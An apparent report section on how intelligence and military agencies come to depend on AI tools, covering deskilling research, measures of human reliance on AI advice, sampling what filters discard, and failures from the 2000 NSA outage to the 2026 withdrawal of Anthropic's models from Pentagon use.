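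Some evidence comes from the Israeli military itself. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported that the military openly said it used AI to select many targets, and credited a system called the Gospel with finding combatants and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties. Abraham explains that the Gospel marks buildings, whereas Lavender marks people. In footage he obtained of a 2023 lecture, the head of the AI centre at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a system, first used in 2021, that ranked people by how closely they resembled known militants. His description is hard to reconcile with the denial, although he did not call the system Lavender and insisted that people made the final decisions.

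*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests that automation bias, fatigue and pressure to approve targets could all explain such short reviews. The officers held different views of the software. B. said he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had just lost a friend. Another thought Lavender's criteria were inaccurate, and a third objected that the training data included civil defence workers. If Abraham's account is right, the army needed Lavender's lists to keep up its rate of strikes, whatever its officers thought of them.

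### Losing the skill to work unaided

An organisation could go back to manual work if its people still knew how. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why they might not. Designers automate what they can, then leave a person to watch the system and take over when it fails. But people learn and keep a skill by using it, and automation leaves them few chances to practise. An operator who has not been running the process also lacks an up-to-date picture of what it is doing. Yet she has to take over when something has gone wrong, which takes more skill than usual.

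Bainbridge, who wrote mainly about industrial plants, noted that the first people to supervise automated systems had learned to do the job by hand, but that later generations would not have that experience. She concluded that the most reliable systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators would rarely practise. An imagery analyst might similarly learn what a normal day at an airfield looks like by examining hundreds of pictures of it. If a detector shows her only the unusual ones, she may never learn this.

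Research on pilots suggests that some skills last better than others. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their hand flying and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even when they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display. Most of an analyst's work is mental, so analysts' skills may be vulnerable too, though the study was small and did not test the pilots before they had used automation.

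The best-known recent evidence of skill loss from AI comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths on the screen. In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without the software, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

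The doctors may have got worse at searching because the software had been doing part of it for them. But the study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, including 734 with the software, so the doctors were much busier and perhaps more tired. Even with the software, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had previously achieved without it. That difference could be due to chance, but it could also mean that fewer of the later patients had adenomas. The study also can't distinguish lost skill from a lapse in attention on days when the software was off, and a doctor might correct such a lapse within a week.

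Searching a video for growths is fairly similar to searching satellite images for vehicles, but much less like translating a call or judging what a foreign government intends. Results from three months are also weak evidence of what happens over ten years. Doctors can check their judgments by sending tissue to a laboratory, but analysts may never learn whether they were right. If analysts' skills declined in the same way, their agency might take much longer to notice.

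An agency can also lose a skill even if no individual analyst does. Many of the military analysts Patterson and colleagues describe served postings of three or four years. If an office with four-year postings adopted a detector, four years later nobody there would ever have done the job without it.

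## How dependence is measured

An office whose staff have always worked with a detector has no earlier results to compare with, so it has to measure its dependence on the tool directly. The method varies with what the tool does. If the tool gives advice, researchers compare people's decisions before and after they see the advice. If it selects material, someone has to look through what it left out. For a whole institution, the simplest test is to switch the tool off and see how much work still gets done.

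### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

The agreement rate is the share of cases in which a person's final answer matches the tool's. The switching rate is the share in which the person changes their first answer after seeing the advice. Horowitz and Kahn reported a switching rate of 23% for their aircraft task. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that eight reported agreement and eight reported switching. Raees and Papangelis point out that neither measure accounts for whether the advice was right.

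A high agreement rate is hard to interpret. Help Net Security's *Analysts got 19 minutes back every hour* (2026) covered customer trials of Stellar Cyber's software, which sorts security alerts. The software and the analysts reached the same verdict 99.7% of the time. Excellent software would produce a figure like that, but so would mediocre software whose users accept nearly all its verdicts. To tell the two apart, the analysts would have to record their verdicts before seeing the software's, and somebody else would have to establish which alerts were real attacks.

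Weight of advice is the equivalent measure for numerical estimates:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If an analyst counts 40 vehicles at a depot, the tool counts 60, and she settles on 55, the weight is her shift of 15 divided by the initial gap of 20, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means she ignored the tool, and 1 means she adopted its number. Like the switching rate, the weight does not depend on the true count, so it is the same whether the depot held 38 vehicles or 58. It is undefined when the two initial estimates are equal and erratic when they are close. If she counted 40, the tool counted 41, and she settled on 43 after a second look, the weight would be 3.

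Researchers could also ask people how much they rely on a tool, but the answers are a rough guide. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who said they relied more on an AI system followed its recommendations more often, but the correlation was 0.425, so their answers accounted for only about 18% of the variation in their behavior. An agency that surveyed its analysts would learn much more about their trust in the tool than about their reliance on it.

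### Two scores for right and wrong advice

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two scores that take correctness into account. Relative AI reliance is how often a person adopts the tool's advice when their first answer was wrong and the advice is right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their first answer when it was right and the advice is wrong. A perfect user would score 100% on both.

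The scores leave out every case in which the person and the tool agreed from the start. If both answer "launcher" and the final answer is "launcher", nobody can tell whether the person relied on the tool or on their own judgment. Older measures include such cases and are therefore harder to interpret. For example, over-reliance is often defined as the share of wrong advice that people end up following, which includes cases they would have got wrong without the tool.

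To see how the measures differ, suppose that an analyst decides whether each of 100 photographs shows a missile launcher, then sees a detector's answer and can change her own. Her first answer and the detector's are both right in 60 cases and both wrong in 10. Only the detector is right in 20, and only the analyst is right in the other 10. She never changes an answer the detector agrees with. She does the task once with plenty of time and once with a long queue waiting.

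| | Without load | Under load |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice adopted, out of 20 | 15 | 18 |
| Correct first answers kept, out of 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Final answers that are right, out of 100 | 79 | 80 |
| Agreement rate | 91% | 96% |
| Switching rate | 21% | 26% |
| Relative AI reliance | 75% | 90% |
| Relative self-reliance | 40% | 20% |

Her accuracy rises by one point under load, but she catches only half as many of the tool's errors. A manager who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the queue had done no harm. He would also not notice that she had stopped adding anything, since the tool alone would get 80 right, compared with 70 for her alone.

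The lost ability matters more if the tool gets worse. If a fault makes the detector wrong in 30 of the 60 cases that it and the analyst both used to get right, only she is right in 40 cases. If her habits stay the same, she keeps 16 of those answers without load, and her total falls from 79 to 61. Under load she keeps 8, and her total falls from 80 to 56. In both conditions she would do better with the detector off, but she has no way of knowing that.

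Accuracy also weights every mistake equally. Under load, the analyst gains three correct answers by following good advice and loses two by following bad advice. She is worse off overall if a mistake caused by the tool does more than 1.5 times the harm of one of her own that goes uncorrected. That could well be true if an adversary has learned which launchers the detector overlooks.

### Reading the scores together

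High relative self-reliance can mean that someone is good at spotting bad advice, or just that they seldom change their mind. The experiment by Schemmer and colleagues shows why the second score is needed. About 200 people recruited online each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with advice from a program. The program was generally 86% accurate, but the researchers picked the reviews so that it was right on exactly half of them. Some participants saw only the program's answer, while others also saw the words that had influenced it most.

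Participants who saw only the verdict had a relative self-reliance of 72% and a relative AI reliance of 30%. Schemmer and colleagues took the 72% to mean that people could recognise wrong advice to a high degree, which seems too generous. Participants switched from a correct answer to follow wrong advice 28% of the time, and from a wrong answer to follow correct advice 30% of the time, so there is very little sign that they could tell the difference. They mostly stuck to their first answer, which was reasonable enough given that nobody had told them how accurate the program was.

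The difference between those two switching rates is a useful summary. It would be zero for someone who accepted all the advice or none of it. For participants who saw only the verdict, the difference was about 1.5 percentage points. Those who also saw the highlighted words adopted 39% of the correct advice and 31% of the wrong advice, a difference of 8 points. In the example with the launchers, the difference falls from 15 points to 10 under load.

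Later studies have used the scores to test whether people judge advice better or are just more willing to follow it. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples adopted more of the correct advice than people whose explanations had none. But they also kept fewer of their own correct answers when the advice was wrong than people who saw no explanation. Both effects are very uncertain in size. The first could be anywhere from 0.3% to 33%, and the second from 1% to 25%. The examples may have made the advice more persuasive without helping people judge whether it was correct.

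In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 percentage points. But participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. Reporting only the overall figure would have made it seem that explanations protected participants against the tool's errors.

### Problems in using the scores

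Relative self-reliance depends on cases that may be rare. The example has only ten such photographs, so a change from four kept answers to two could easily be luck. A researcher would need about 80 such cases in each condition to reliably detect a fall from 40% to 20%. That means 800 photographs per condition if one in ten is of this kind, or 8,000 if the tool is so good that only one in a hundred is. How well people catch a tool's errors therefore gets harder to measure as the tool improves, although analysts may well be checking it less by then. Planting known errors among the tool's outputs solves this problem if they look like the errors the tool actually makes.

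The scores also require an answer given before the person sees the advice. Twenty of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed collected one. Analysts normally see the tool's output first, which seems to make people rely on it more. An agency that asked for an answer beforehand might therefore measure less reliance than its analysts normally show. It could instead give similar cases to two groups, one with the tool and one without, and compare their mistakes. This comparison would show how the tool affects the group but not which individuals it misled.

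Measuring dependence also requires someone to know the right answer. An agency can stage a test with its own vehicles if the task is to identify a vehicle in a photograph, but it may never find out whether a judgement about a foreign minister's intentions was correct. The published experiments avoid this problem by using tasks with known answers, and Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 recruited novices. About a third also used a simulated AI rather than a real one.

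Drafted text poses a different measurement problem, because a writer can do more with a draft than accept or reject it. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2025), 34 people wrote answers to employees' questions with help from a language model that sometimes invented facts. Participants often wrote their own correct answer and then added the model's text to the end, even when the two conflicted. It is unclear whether to call that reliance on the tool or on themselves. For the drafting tools that the CIA is planning, a better measure might be the share of planted false statements that remain in the finished report. That measure would not detect an accurate draft that left out the one source that disagreed.

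### Sampling what the tool discards

None of these scores apply to items an analyst never sees, because she gives no first or final answer on them. To measure how much a filter misses, someone has to read a random sample of what it discarded.

Suppose that a filter discards 1,000,000 messages in a week and that analysts find 500 relevant ones among those it passes on. They then read 3,000 of the discarded messages at random and find 3 that are relevant. That is one in a thousand, so the filter probably missed about 1,000 altogether:

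1,000,000 × 3 / 3,000 = 1,000

recall = 500 / (500 + 1,000) = 33%

This estimate rests on only three relevant messages, and another random sample of the same size could easily have contained one or six. Allowing for that, the 95% range is about 200 to 2,900 for the number of relevant messages missed, and about 15% to 71% for recall. The agency has learned that its filter misses many relevant messages, but not whether it finds most of them or only a small fraction.

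At a minute each, reading the 3,000 messages takes 50 hours. A sample ten times as large, if it contained 30 relevant messages, would narrow the range for recall to between 26% and 43%, but reading it would take 500 hours, about three months' work for one analyst. An office that bought the filter because it was short of analysts may be unwilling to spend that much time. Even if none of the 3,000 messages were relevant, the filter could still have missed up to about 1,000.

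Readers' mistakes matter a great deal at such low rates. If readers wrongly marked one irrelevant message in a thousand as relevant, a sample of 3,000 would contain about three apparent misses even if the filter had missed nothing. A second reader should therefore check every apparent miss, which takes little time because there are so few. Finding relevant messages that the first reader overlooked takes longer, because someone has to read the whole sample again.

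Recall gives every relevant message equal weight, even when it is estimated precisely, so a filter could find 95% of them and miss the only one that gave the date of an attack.

### The lawyers who thought they had found most of it

*An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) is the classic demonstration of why such sampling is necessary. Blair and Maron tested an IBM search program on just under 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages, that a large company needed to defend a lawsuit. The two main defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals who knew the case turned them into searches. The lawyers said beforehand that they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents. They read what the paralegals found, asked for as many further searches as they liked, and stopped only when they stated in writing that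 they were satisfied.

Blair and Maron then drew random samples from documents that the searches had not returned. The lawyers judged these samples without knowing that the documents had not come from their own searches. Across the 40 requests that Blair and Maron measured, the searches had found an average of 20% of the relevant documents. The best search found 79% and the worst under 3%.

The real figures were probably lower still. Fewer than 2% of the documents were relevant to most requests, so a random sample of the whole collection would have had to be enormous. Blair and Maron instead sampled the parts where they expected to find relevant documents and did not count any elsewhere, so their 20% is an upper estimate. An agency would have a much harder time if only one in a thousand of its discarded messages were relevant. It could sample more heavily from messages that scored just below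 the threshold, but would then learn little about relevant messages that the tool had scored very low.

The lawyers' confidence is understandable, because on average 79% of the documents they received were relevant. Blair and Maron suspected that the lawyers might have been judging the search by these documents, and tested this. Searches that satisfied the lawyers at once were slightly more precise, at 85%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Experience with the case did not help much either. When the lawyers ran five of the searches themselves, they found 15% of the relevant documents on average, compared with 11% for the paralegals, and that difference could also have been due to chance.

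The program matched words, so its users had to guess which words the useful documents contained. Modern search tools can also match meanings, so the 20% figure cannot be assumed to apply to them. But their users still see only what the tools return. The analysts in the Ariane study had the same problem sixteen years later.

### Working with the tool switched off

For an institution, the most direct measure of dependence is the share of its normal work that it loses without the tool:

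dependence = 1 − (output without the tool / output with the tool)

The office described earlier examined its whole load with the tool but could examine only 22.5% of it without the tool, so its dependence was 77.5%. The two outputs have to meet the same standard, because if the analysts kept up without the tool by glancing at each picture, the formula would give a dependence of zero.

*Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (Di Santi and Florida, 2026) recommends repeated "AI-off" assessments to measure how a person's unaided performance changes over time. The Polish study of colonoscopies made a similar comparison, but with different patients before and after. Di Santi and Florida also define a "dependency ratio", the tool's performance alone divided by the performance of the person and tool together. That ratio is less useful for an agency. If an analyst and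 a detector each find 80% of launchers alone and 82% together, the ratio is 0.98, which Di Santi and Florida would class as dominated by AI. Yet removing the detector would reduce the share of launchers found by only two percentage points. They advise reading their measures together and have so far tested them only in computer simulations.

A realistic test of how analysts work without the tool would need the full load of incoming material. An analyst who does well on 20 photographs in a quiet training room might be overwhelmed during a normal shift. A one-day test would also probably be too easy, because staff can work unusually hard for a day and still remember what the tool showed them the day before. An agency could hardly switch off a live warning system for a month, but it could replay a month of old data to a team that had not seen it.

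There is no public record of an American agency doing this with its current AI tools. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Maven, recalled in 2026 that before such platforms staff spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it, according to CSIS. He was probably speaking loosely, and about people who were used to working that way. Today's analysts might do worse without the tools, partly because they may no longer have the older systems. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, says Maven Smart System has already replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems, according to ExecutiveGov.

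### Time to recover and time to replace

An agency may tolerate a large loss for an hour but not for a week, so how long the loss lasts also matters. Time to recover is the time from a failure until the work is back to normal, which can be much longer than the time it takes to repair the tool.

The same office receives 4,000 items an hour. Its 20 analysts can handle 4,800 an hour with the tool and 900 without it. If the tool fails for ten hours, 31,000 items pile up. Once the tool works again, the analysts can handle only 800 more items an hour than arrive, so they need another 39 hours to clear the backlog. The technicians would report a ten-hour outage, but the office would be behind for about two days. It could catch up at once by discarding the backlog, and a measure based only on delay would then make the recovery look excellent.

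Planned tests of recovery are rare in public, but accidents sometimes provide one, as a computer failure at NSA did in January 2000.

One measure of dependence is the time it takes to replace a supplier, from losing one company's product until another's does the same work to the same standard. After the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026, the president ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models within six months, but replacing them could take more or less time than that. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and that he could not easily turn on other models in classified systems. Systems need security approval before they can operate, which can take up to 18 months according to ExecutiveGov, though the Pentagon is trying to shorten this. Three other companies have since agreed to provide models on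 classified networks. The replacement time will not be known until one of those models does the same work on Maven and someone has checked that it does it as well.

### Review times and override rates

Software can automatically record how long an agency's staff spend on each of a tool's outputs and how often they overrule the tool, so the agency can measure both without switching anything off.

A very short review time is good evidence that the analyst didn't properly check the output, since nobody can check a summary against forty reports in 20 seconds. A long review time is much weaker evidence of a careful check, because the analyst may have been doing something else. Average review times also hide differences between cases. If an agency knew which outputs were wrong, it could see whether analysts spent longer on those. Analysts who take 15 seconds over every output, right or wrong, are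 probably not noticing the difference.

An override rate is uninformative without the tool's error rate. Suppose that analysts overrule 3% of a detector's labels. If 5% of the labels are wrong, they might be catching as much as 60% of the errors. If half are wrong, they catch 6% at most. In general,

share of errors caught ≤ override rate / error rate

The true share may be lower, because some of the overrides may be mistakes. To find out, a second analyst would have to recheck samples of both the labels the first analyst accepted and those she overruled. A target for overrides would make this problem worse, because busy analysts could meet it by rejecting a few labels at random.

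Maven's history shows why both rates are needed. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of a book about the project by the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson, reports that more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong. Special operations troops in Somalia found the first version useless and disconnected it, which amounts to overruling all of its output. In a later passage that Kraus quotes, an officer describes agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." By then the algorithm may have been accurate enough to justify this, or the officer may have stopped checking. The quotation alone doesn't show which, and the Pentagon has published neither rate.

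GZERO Media (2026) reports Manson's account that Maven Smart System could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards, while people's ability to verify or cross-check was eroding. If the same number of people reviewed five times as many targets in the same hours, they would have a fifth of the time for each. But the military may have added reviewers, and the fivefold figure appears to come from an anonymous NGA official whom Manson quotes in her book.

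### What agencies publish

The figures that agencies do release are mostly counts of users and output. Both can rise or fall whether or not dependence changes. In the office that gradually lost its ability to work by hand, the number of users halved while dependence rose from zero to more than three-quarters. Output doubled, but it would also have doubled if the agency had kept enough trained staff to do all the work by hand.

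Maven's 20,000 users are a measure of adoption, and the 40% increase in the imagery analysts sorted through in a year is a measure of throughput. The number of targets that the 18th Airborne Corps passed to Ukraine with Maven's help, which reached 267 on the busiest day according to Kraus, also measures throughput. Estimating dependence would require knowing how many of those 267 targets the corps could have found without Maven.

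Some output figures may have little to do with AI. Whitworth said in a speech that NGA had sustained a nearly eightfold increase in "key publication rates" during his three years as director (*VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Sym*, 2025). He was referring to products that cabinet members read, and he remarked that world events kept providing new material. Wars in Ukraine and the Middle East could have increased demand for NGA's reports even if its software had stayed the same.

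User counts may also overstate how much analysts rely on these tools. SCSP's *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026) argues that American intelligence and defence organisations still rely mainly on people to analyse imagery, although computer vision is ready. SCSP wants faster adoption, so it has a reason to emphasise the gap. Still, its claim is compatible with 20,000 people having used Maven, because many of them might open it only occasionally or recheck everything by hand.

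### Maven's accuracy and that of soldiers

Only one set of public figures directly compares Maven's accuracy with people's, and it is more than two years old. *NYT* (York, 2024), a Kyiv Independent article, relayed a Bloomberg report that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven was closer to 60%, falling to 30% in snow. The models have changed a great deal since then, so these figures are now mainly of historical interest. NGA claims the models now meet or exceed human detection, but there seem to be no newer public figures for comparison.

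The 2024 figures also omit the number of false alarms, the number of images and the time the soldiers had. They apparently measure only how often a real tank was recognised, so a detector that labelled every tractor as a tank could still score 100%.

The accuracy figures also don't show how much anyone depended on Maven. An army with a thousand times more imagery than its soldiers can look at might rely heavily on a detector that finds 60% of tanks, while one with only a few pictures might rely very little on a detector that finds 95%. The effect of Maven's lower accuracy depends on whether soldiers use it as advice or to select which images they open. If they also searched every image themselves, they and Maven could together find about 94% of the tanks, provided their mistakes were unrelated. If they opened only flagged images, they would find about 50%, and at most about 25% in snow.

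## Failures when tools break, degrade or are withdrawn

An outage, a silent failure and a withdrawal can all expose an analyst's dependence on a tool, but they leave her in different positions. An outage, such as a crashed network, is obvious. A silent failure is easier to miss. If snow halves the share of tanks that a detector finds, the analyst sees fewer boxes on her screen and could easily take this for a quiet day. In a withdrawal, a supplier or a government takes away a tool that may have been working perfectly.

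| | What the analyst sees | What she can fall back on | Why catching up is hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | A dead screen, or no new items | Manual work, another site, stored data | New items keep arriving while the old ones wait |
| Silent failure | A normal screen with items missing or wrong | The same things, but she doesn't know she needs them | Nobody knows which past results were wrong |
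| Withdrawal | A notice with a date, then a different tool or none | A substitute, if one has security approval | Staff rebuild their procedures while doing their usual work |

### The NSA outage of January 2000

On the evening of 24 January 2000, the computer network at NSA's headquarters in Fort Meade, Maryland, stopped working. Satellites and listening posts kept collecting, but headquarters could no longer process what they sent. NSA director Michael Hayden (2000) blamed a "software anomaly" in *Message from the Director re: Major Systems Failure*, a note to staff that the agency declassified in 2012.

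NSA told the press that the problem had affected its systems for 72 hours. Hayden wrote in a message that the agency regained its operating capability late on Friday, about four days after the failure. *NSA Blackout Reveals Downside Of Secrecy* (Drogin, 2000), a Los Angeles Times article based partly on an interview with Hayden, put the restart early on Friday. The accounts probably differ on how much of the network had to be running to count as restored.

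Many analysts did not notice the failure at first because a blizzard had closed the offices for two days. They learned of it on the Thursday, when Hayden called an emergency meeting of the whole headquarters staff. He told them that the outage was secret because adversaries must not know that the agency was crippled. NSA's *Preliminary Assessment of the Network Outage* (2000) reports that people who needed to know the state of the network had trouble finding out and often got conflicting answers. It also argues that the agency should have set up its crisis cell earlier.

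Other parts of NSA took over some of the load, and buffers held the incoming data until headquarters could process it. Plans made only weeks earlier for the year 2000 date problem helped staff decide which systems to restart first. Martin's *National Security Meltdown* reports a later CBS News interview in which Hayden described headquarters as "brain dead" but said that sites around the world had kept "some residual ability".

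### Why the network failed

Hayden told Drogin that the anomaly had occurred in a "complex network running near capacity". *Computer failure at NSA irks intelligence panels* (Sullivan, 2000), a Baltimore Sun report of 2 February, says NSA officials went further and blamed the outage on an overload of daily information. This is plausible, but two days later NSA's internal team was still trying to establish what had triggered it. The team found no evidence of malicious action and no inherent fault in the vendors' equipment.

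NSA's internal team ranked a lack of money and staff first among the underlying causes, and a lack of action by management second. Outside experts, whom the Director of Central Intelligence had asked for an independent review, instead called management the fundamental problem in NSA's *Steering Committee Final Report*. They said the technical faults resulted from it and criticised a tendency to blame every problem on resources.

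The two diagnoses are related. The internal team noted that NSA had lost money and people without giving up any of its missions, so it had to neglect something. According to the outside experts, it had put readiness for missions far ahead of modernising its network or even maintaining it. They compared NSA to a car owner too busy to have the oil changed, which does little harm for a few days but not for a year or two.

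Neither group thought the failure should have surprised anyone. NSA's inspector general had found similar problems in a survey that ended in March 1999. On 22 December, a month before the network failed, an internal review had recommended upgrades to it, and technicians installed many planned upgrades while it was down. The internal team also complained that managers often ignored their own technical experts.

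### What NSA lost

In its press statement of 29 January, NSA said it was confident that it had lost no significant intelligence and that it had almost finished processing the backlog. Hayden was more cautious in his message to staff two days later, writing that very little data had been lost and that a great deal of work remained.

Others took the outage more seriously. Porter Goss, who chaired the House Intelligence Committee, said its effect could have been "anything but minimal" and that the country was lucky it had not come during an international crisis. He was also arguing for more money for the agency's computers. Hayden himself had warned his staff during the outage that national security had rarely been at such risk. Neither statement shows that NSA missed anything in particular. In Israel, a fault reportedly hit an intelligence system on the night before the attack of 7 October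 2023.

Still, NSA could not have had enough evidence for its claim, because it had not finished examining the backlog and so could not know that nothing significant was in it. Stored intelligence can also lose its value before anyone reads it. An intercept about a Wednesday meeting may still be in the buffer on Friday, but that is too late for anyone who wanted to watch the meeting.

### Clearing the backlog

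In the earlier example, an office whose tool failed for ten hours needed about 39 more to catch up. More generally, suppose that an outage lasts for a time T, that a fallback handles a share f of the normal load in the meantime, and that ρ, again the load as a fraction of capacity, is below 1. The time needed to clear the backlog is

T × (1 − f) × ρ / (1 − ρ)

For an outage of three days, this gives:

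| Normal load as a share of capacity | Days to clear the backlog, no fallback | Days if a fallback handles half the load |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 1.5 |
| 80% | 12 | 6 |
| 90% | 27 | 13.5 |
| 95% | 57 | 28.5 |

The formula casts some doubt on NSA's statement that it had nearly cleared the backlog about a day after the restart. With no fallback, that would have required about four times the capacity the normal load needed, which seems unlikely for a network running near its limit. Either the other sites handled much of the load, or analysts added capacity by working round the clock, as Hayden said they did, or they skimmed or skipped part of the backlog. Probably all three happened to some degree. Analysts would have had good reason to skip the oldest items, but doing so would have made it harder to know what the agency had missed.

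### Failures without an alarm

NSA's staff at least knew when their outage began and that the buffered data needed attention, but a silent failure leaves no record of when it began or which data need attention.

Suppose a name-search tool stops matching alternative spellings after an update. Analysts run 200 searches a day, and 5% of them depend on those spellings. Ten searches a day now return incomplete results, but each looks like an ordinary search that found little. If somebody discovers the fault after 90 days, 900 of the 18,000 searches were incomplete. Nobody knows which, so the office has to repeat them all. A computer can do that overnight, but analysts then have to read the new results and reconsider every decision they based on the old ones. At ten minutes for each of the 900, that is 150 hours of unscheduled work.

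The manual methods that help in an outage would also help here. An analyst who suspected the tool could try other spellings herself or call a colleague at another agency, but a search that returns nothing gives her no reason to suspect it.

### Flight 253

On 25 December 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a 23-year-old Nigerian, tried to set off a bomb hidden in his underwear on Northwest Airlines Flight 253 from Amsterdam to Detroit. The bomb burned but did not explode properly, and passengers and crew overpowered him. The previous month, his father had told American officials at the embassy in Nigeria that he feared his son had become involved with extremists in Yemen. Intelligence agencies also held pieces of information about him and about a plot by al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen, but nobody connected them in time.

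The White House published a summary of its review in January 2010, and the Senate Intelligence Committee published an unclassified summary of its own review in May. Both described weak tools as well as human mistakes. The White House reviewers found that the agencies' technology did not correlate data well enough to bring the relevant threat information to analysts' attention. The Senate committee listed 14 points of failure, most of them decisions by people or organisations.

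One of the 14 was a silent failure in the strict sense. Someone had set up an FBI counterterrorism analyst's computer profile incorrectly, which kept the analyst from reaching databases that held relevant reports. When a search leaves out a database without showing an error, the analyst has no reason to report a problem.

Someone at the State Department misspelled Abdulmutallab's name, the search tool did not catch the mistake, and officials at first wrongly believed that he had no valid American visa. People often misspell transliterated names, and a search that offered near matches could have found his visa despite the mistake. The White House reviewers did not think the error decided the outcome, because officials would have revoked the visa only if the intelligence agencies had first pieced together the threat.

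Other failures had little to do with software. CIA analysts ran a limited search on the name and missed important reports. Staff at the National Counterterrorism Center, which compiles the government's main database of suspected terrorists, did not research him further after his father's warning. Analysts were also concentrating on threats to American interests inside Yemen, so they had less reason to look for a man on his way to Detroit.

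The case is therefore better evidence that the tools were inadequate than that they broke. Agencies had stored far more than any analyst could read and depended on searches to connect related information. The tools failed to do this every day, but nobody investigated why until after an attempted bombing.

### Fort Hood

Seven weeks before the attempted bombing, on 5 November 2009, an Army psychiatrist named Nidal Hasan shot and killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas. The FBI had been reading messages to Anwar al-Awlaki, an American-born preacher in Yemen who later also inspired Abdulmutallab. It collected all 18 messages that Hasan sent Awlaki between December 2008 and June 2009, along with Awlaki's two replies.

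William Webster, a former director of the FBI and the CIA, led an independent commission that reported on the case in 2012. The FBI kept the messages in a database called DWS-EDMS. In San Diego, one agent and one analyst did most of the review, working through many thousands of items alongside their other duties. They noticed Hasan's early messages and in January 2009 sent the FBI in Washington a lead, a request to look into him.

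Hasan kept writing, and the San Diego reviewers kept opening his messages. The software did not automatically link a new message to the earlier ones or to the lead, and never had. The reviewers had to remember a name they had seen weeks earlier among thousands of other items, and for most of the later messages they did not make the connection. Each message displayed correctly, so no alarm could have gone off.

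Delay and misjudgement in Washington did at least as much damage. Nearly 50 days passed before anyone there assigned the lead. The officer who received it waited another 90 days, then spent about four hours on it. He checked Hasan's military records and decided against an interview. He did not know that DWS-EDMS existed, so he judged Hasan from the messages San Diego had forwarded, although the database already held many more.

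That last mistake is hard to classify. The database worked, and a search would have taken minutes, but nobody had told or trained the officer to make one. He had never heard of the tool, so for him the result was the same as if it had failed silently. Neither a better database alone nor more care from an officer who still didn't know where to look would have prevented the mistake.

The commission found that FBI personnel had made mistakes but thought it unfair to hold individuals responsible for the shooting, given their workload, the rules and the technology of the time. It recommended improvements to all three. San Diego's reviewers would have looked excellent by the measures in the previous section, because they opened the items the system gave them, but completeness of review is a poor measure of whether reviewers can see how one item bears on another.

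### The order to stop using Anthropic's models

The clearest case of withdrawal began on 27 February 2026, when President Trump ordered the federal government to stop using products from Anthropic, whose Claude models were built into Maven Smart System. The order removed tools that worked and that people wanted to keep using.

Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about who decides what the military may do with a model. *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, in The Vanguard USA, summarises the company's later court petition. According to the petition, the Pentagon started using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government, then in September 2025 insisted on access for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it gave up all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

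The Pentagon said that both categories have many grey areas and that it could not argue over individual cases with a private company, as Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026) reported. It held that the military has its own standards for using the tools it has bought. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company could not "in good conscience" agree to the request.

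Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security. His statement, quoted in Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026), barred every military contractor from any commercial activity with the company. The Pentagon formally notified Anthropic in early March, a move that Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) called unprecedented.

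Hegseth gave the military six months to replace the models. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day, so the military had to make the switch while relying on the models in a war.

### How long the replacement took

In mid-March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products being used in the Iran operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). If Anthropic's service had ended overnight, the people using them would presumably have had no substitute for at least that month.

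The six months ran out on 27 August. Two weeks later, Emil Michael of the Pentagon told reporters that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved to other companies' models. He said all the Maven work had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

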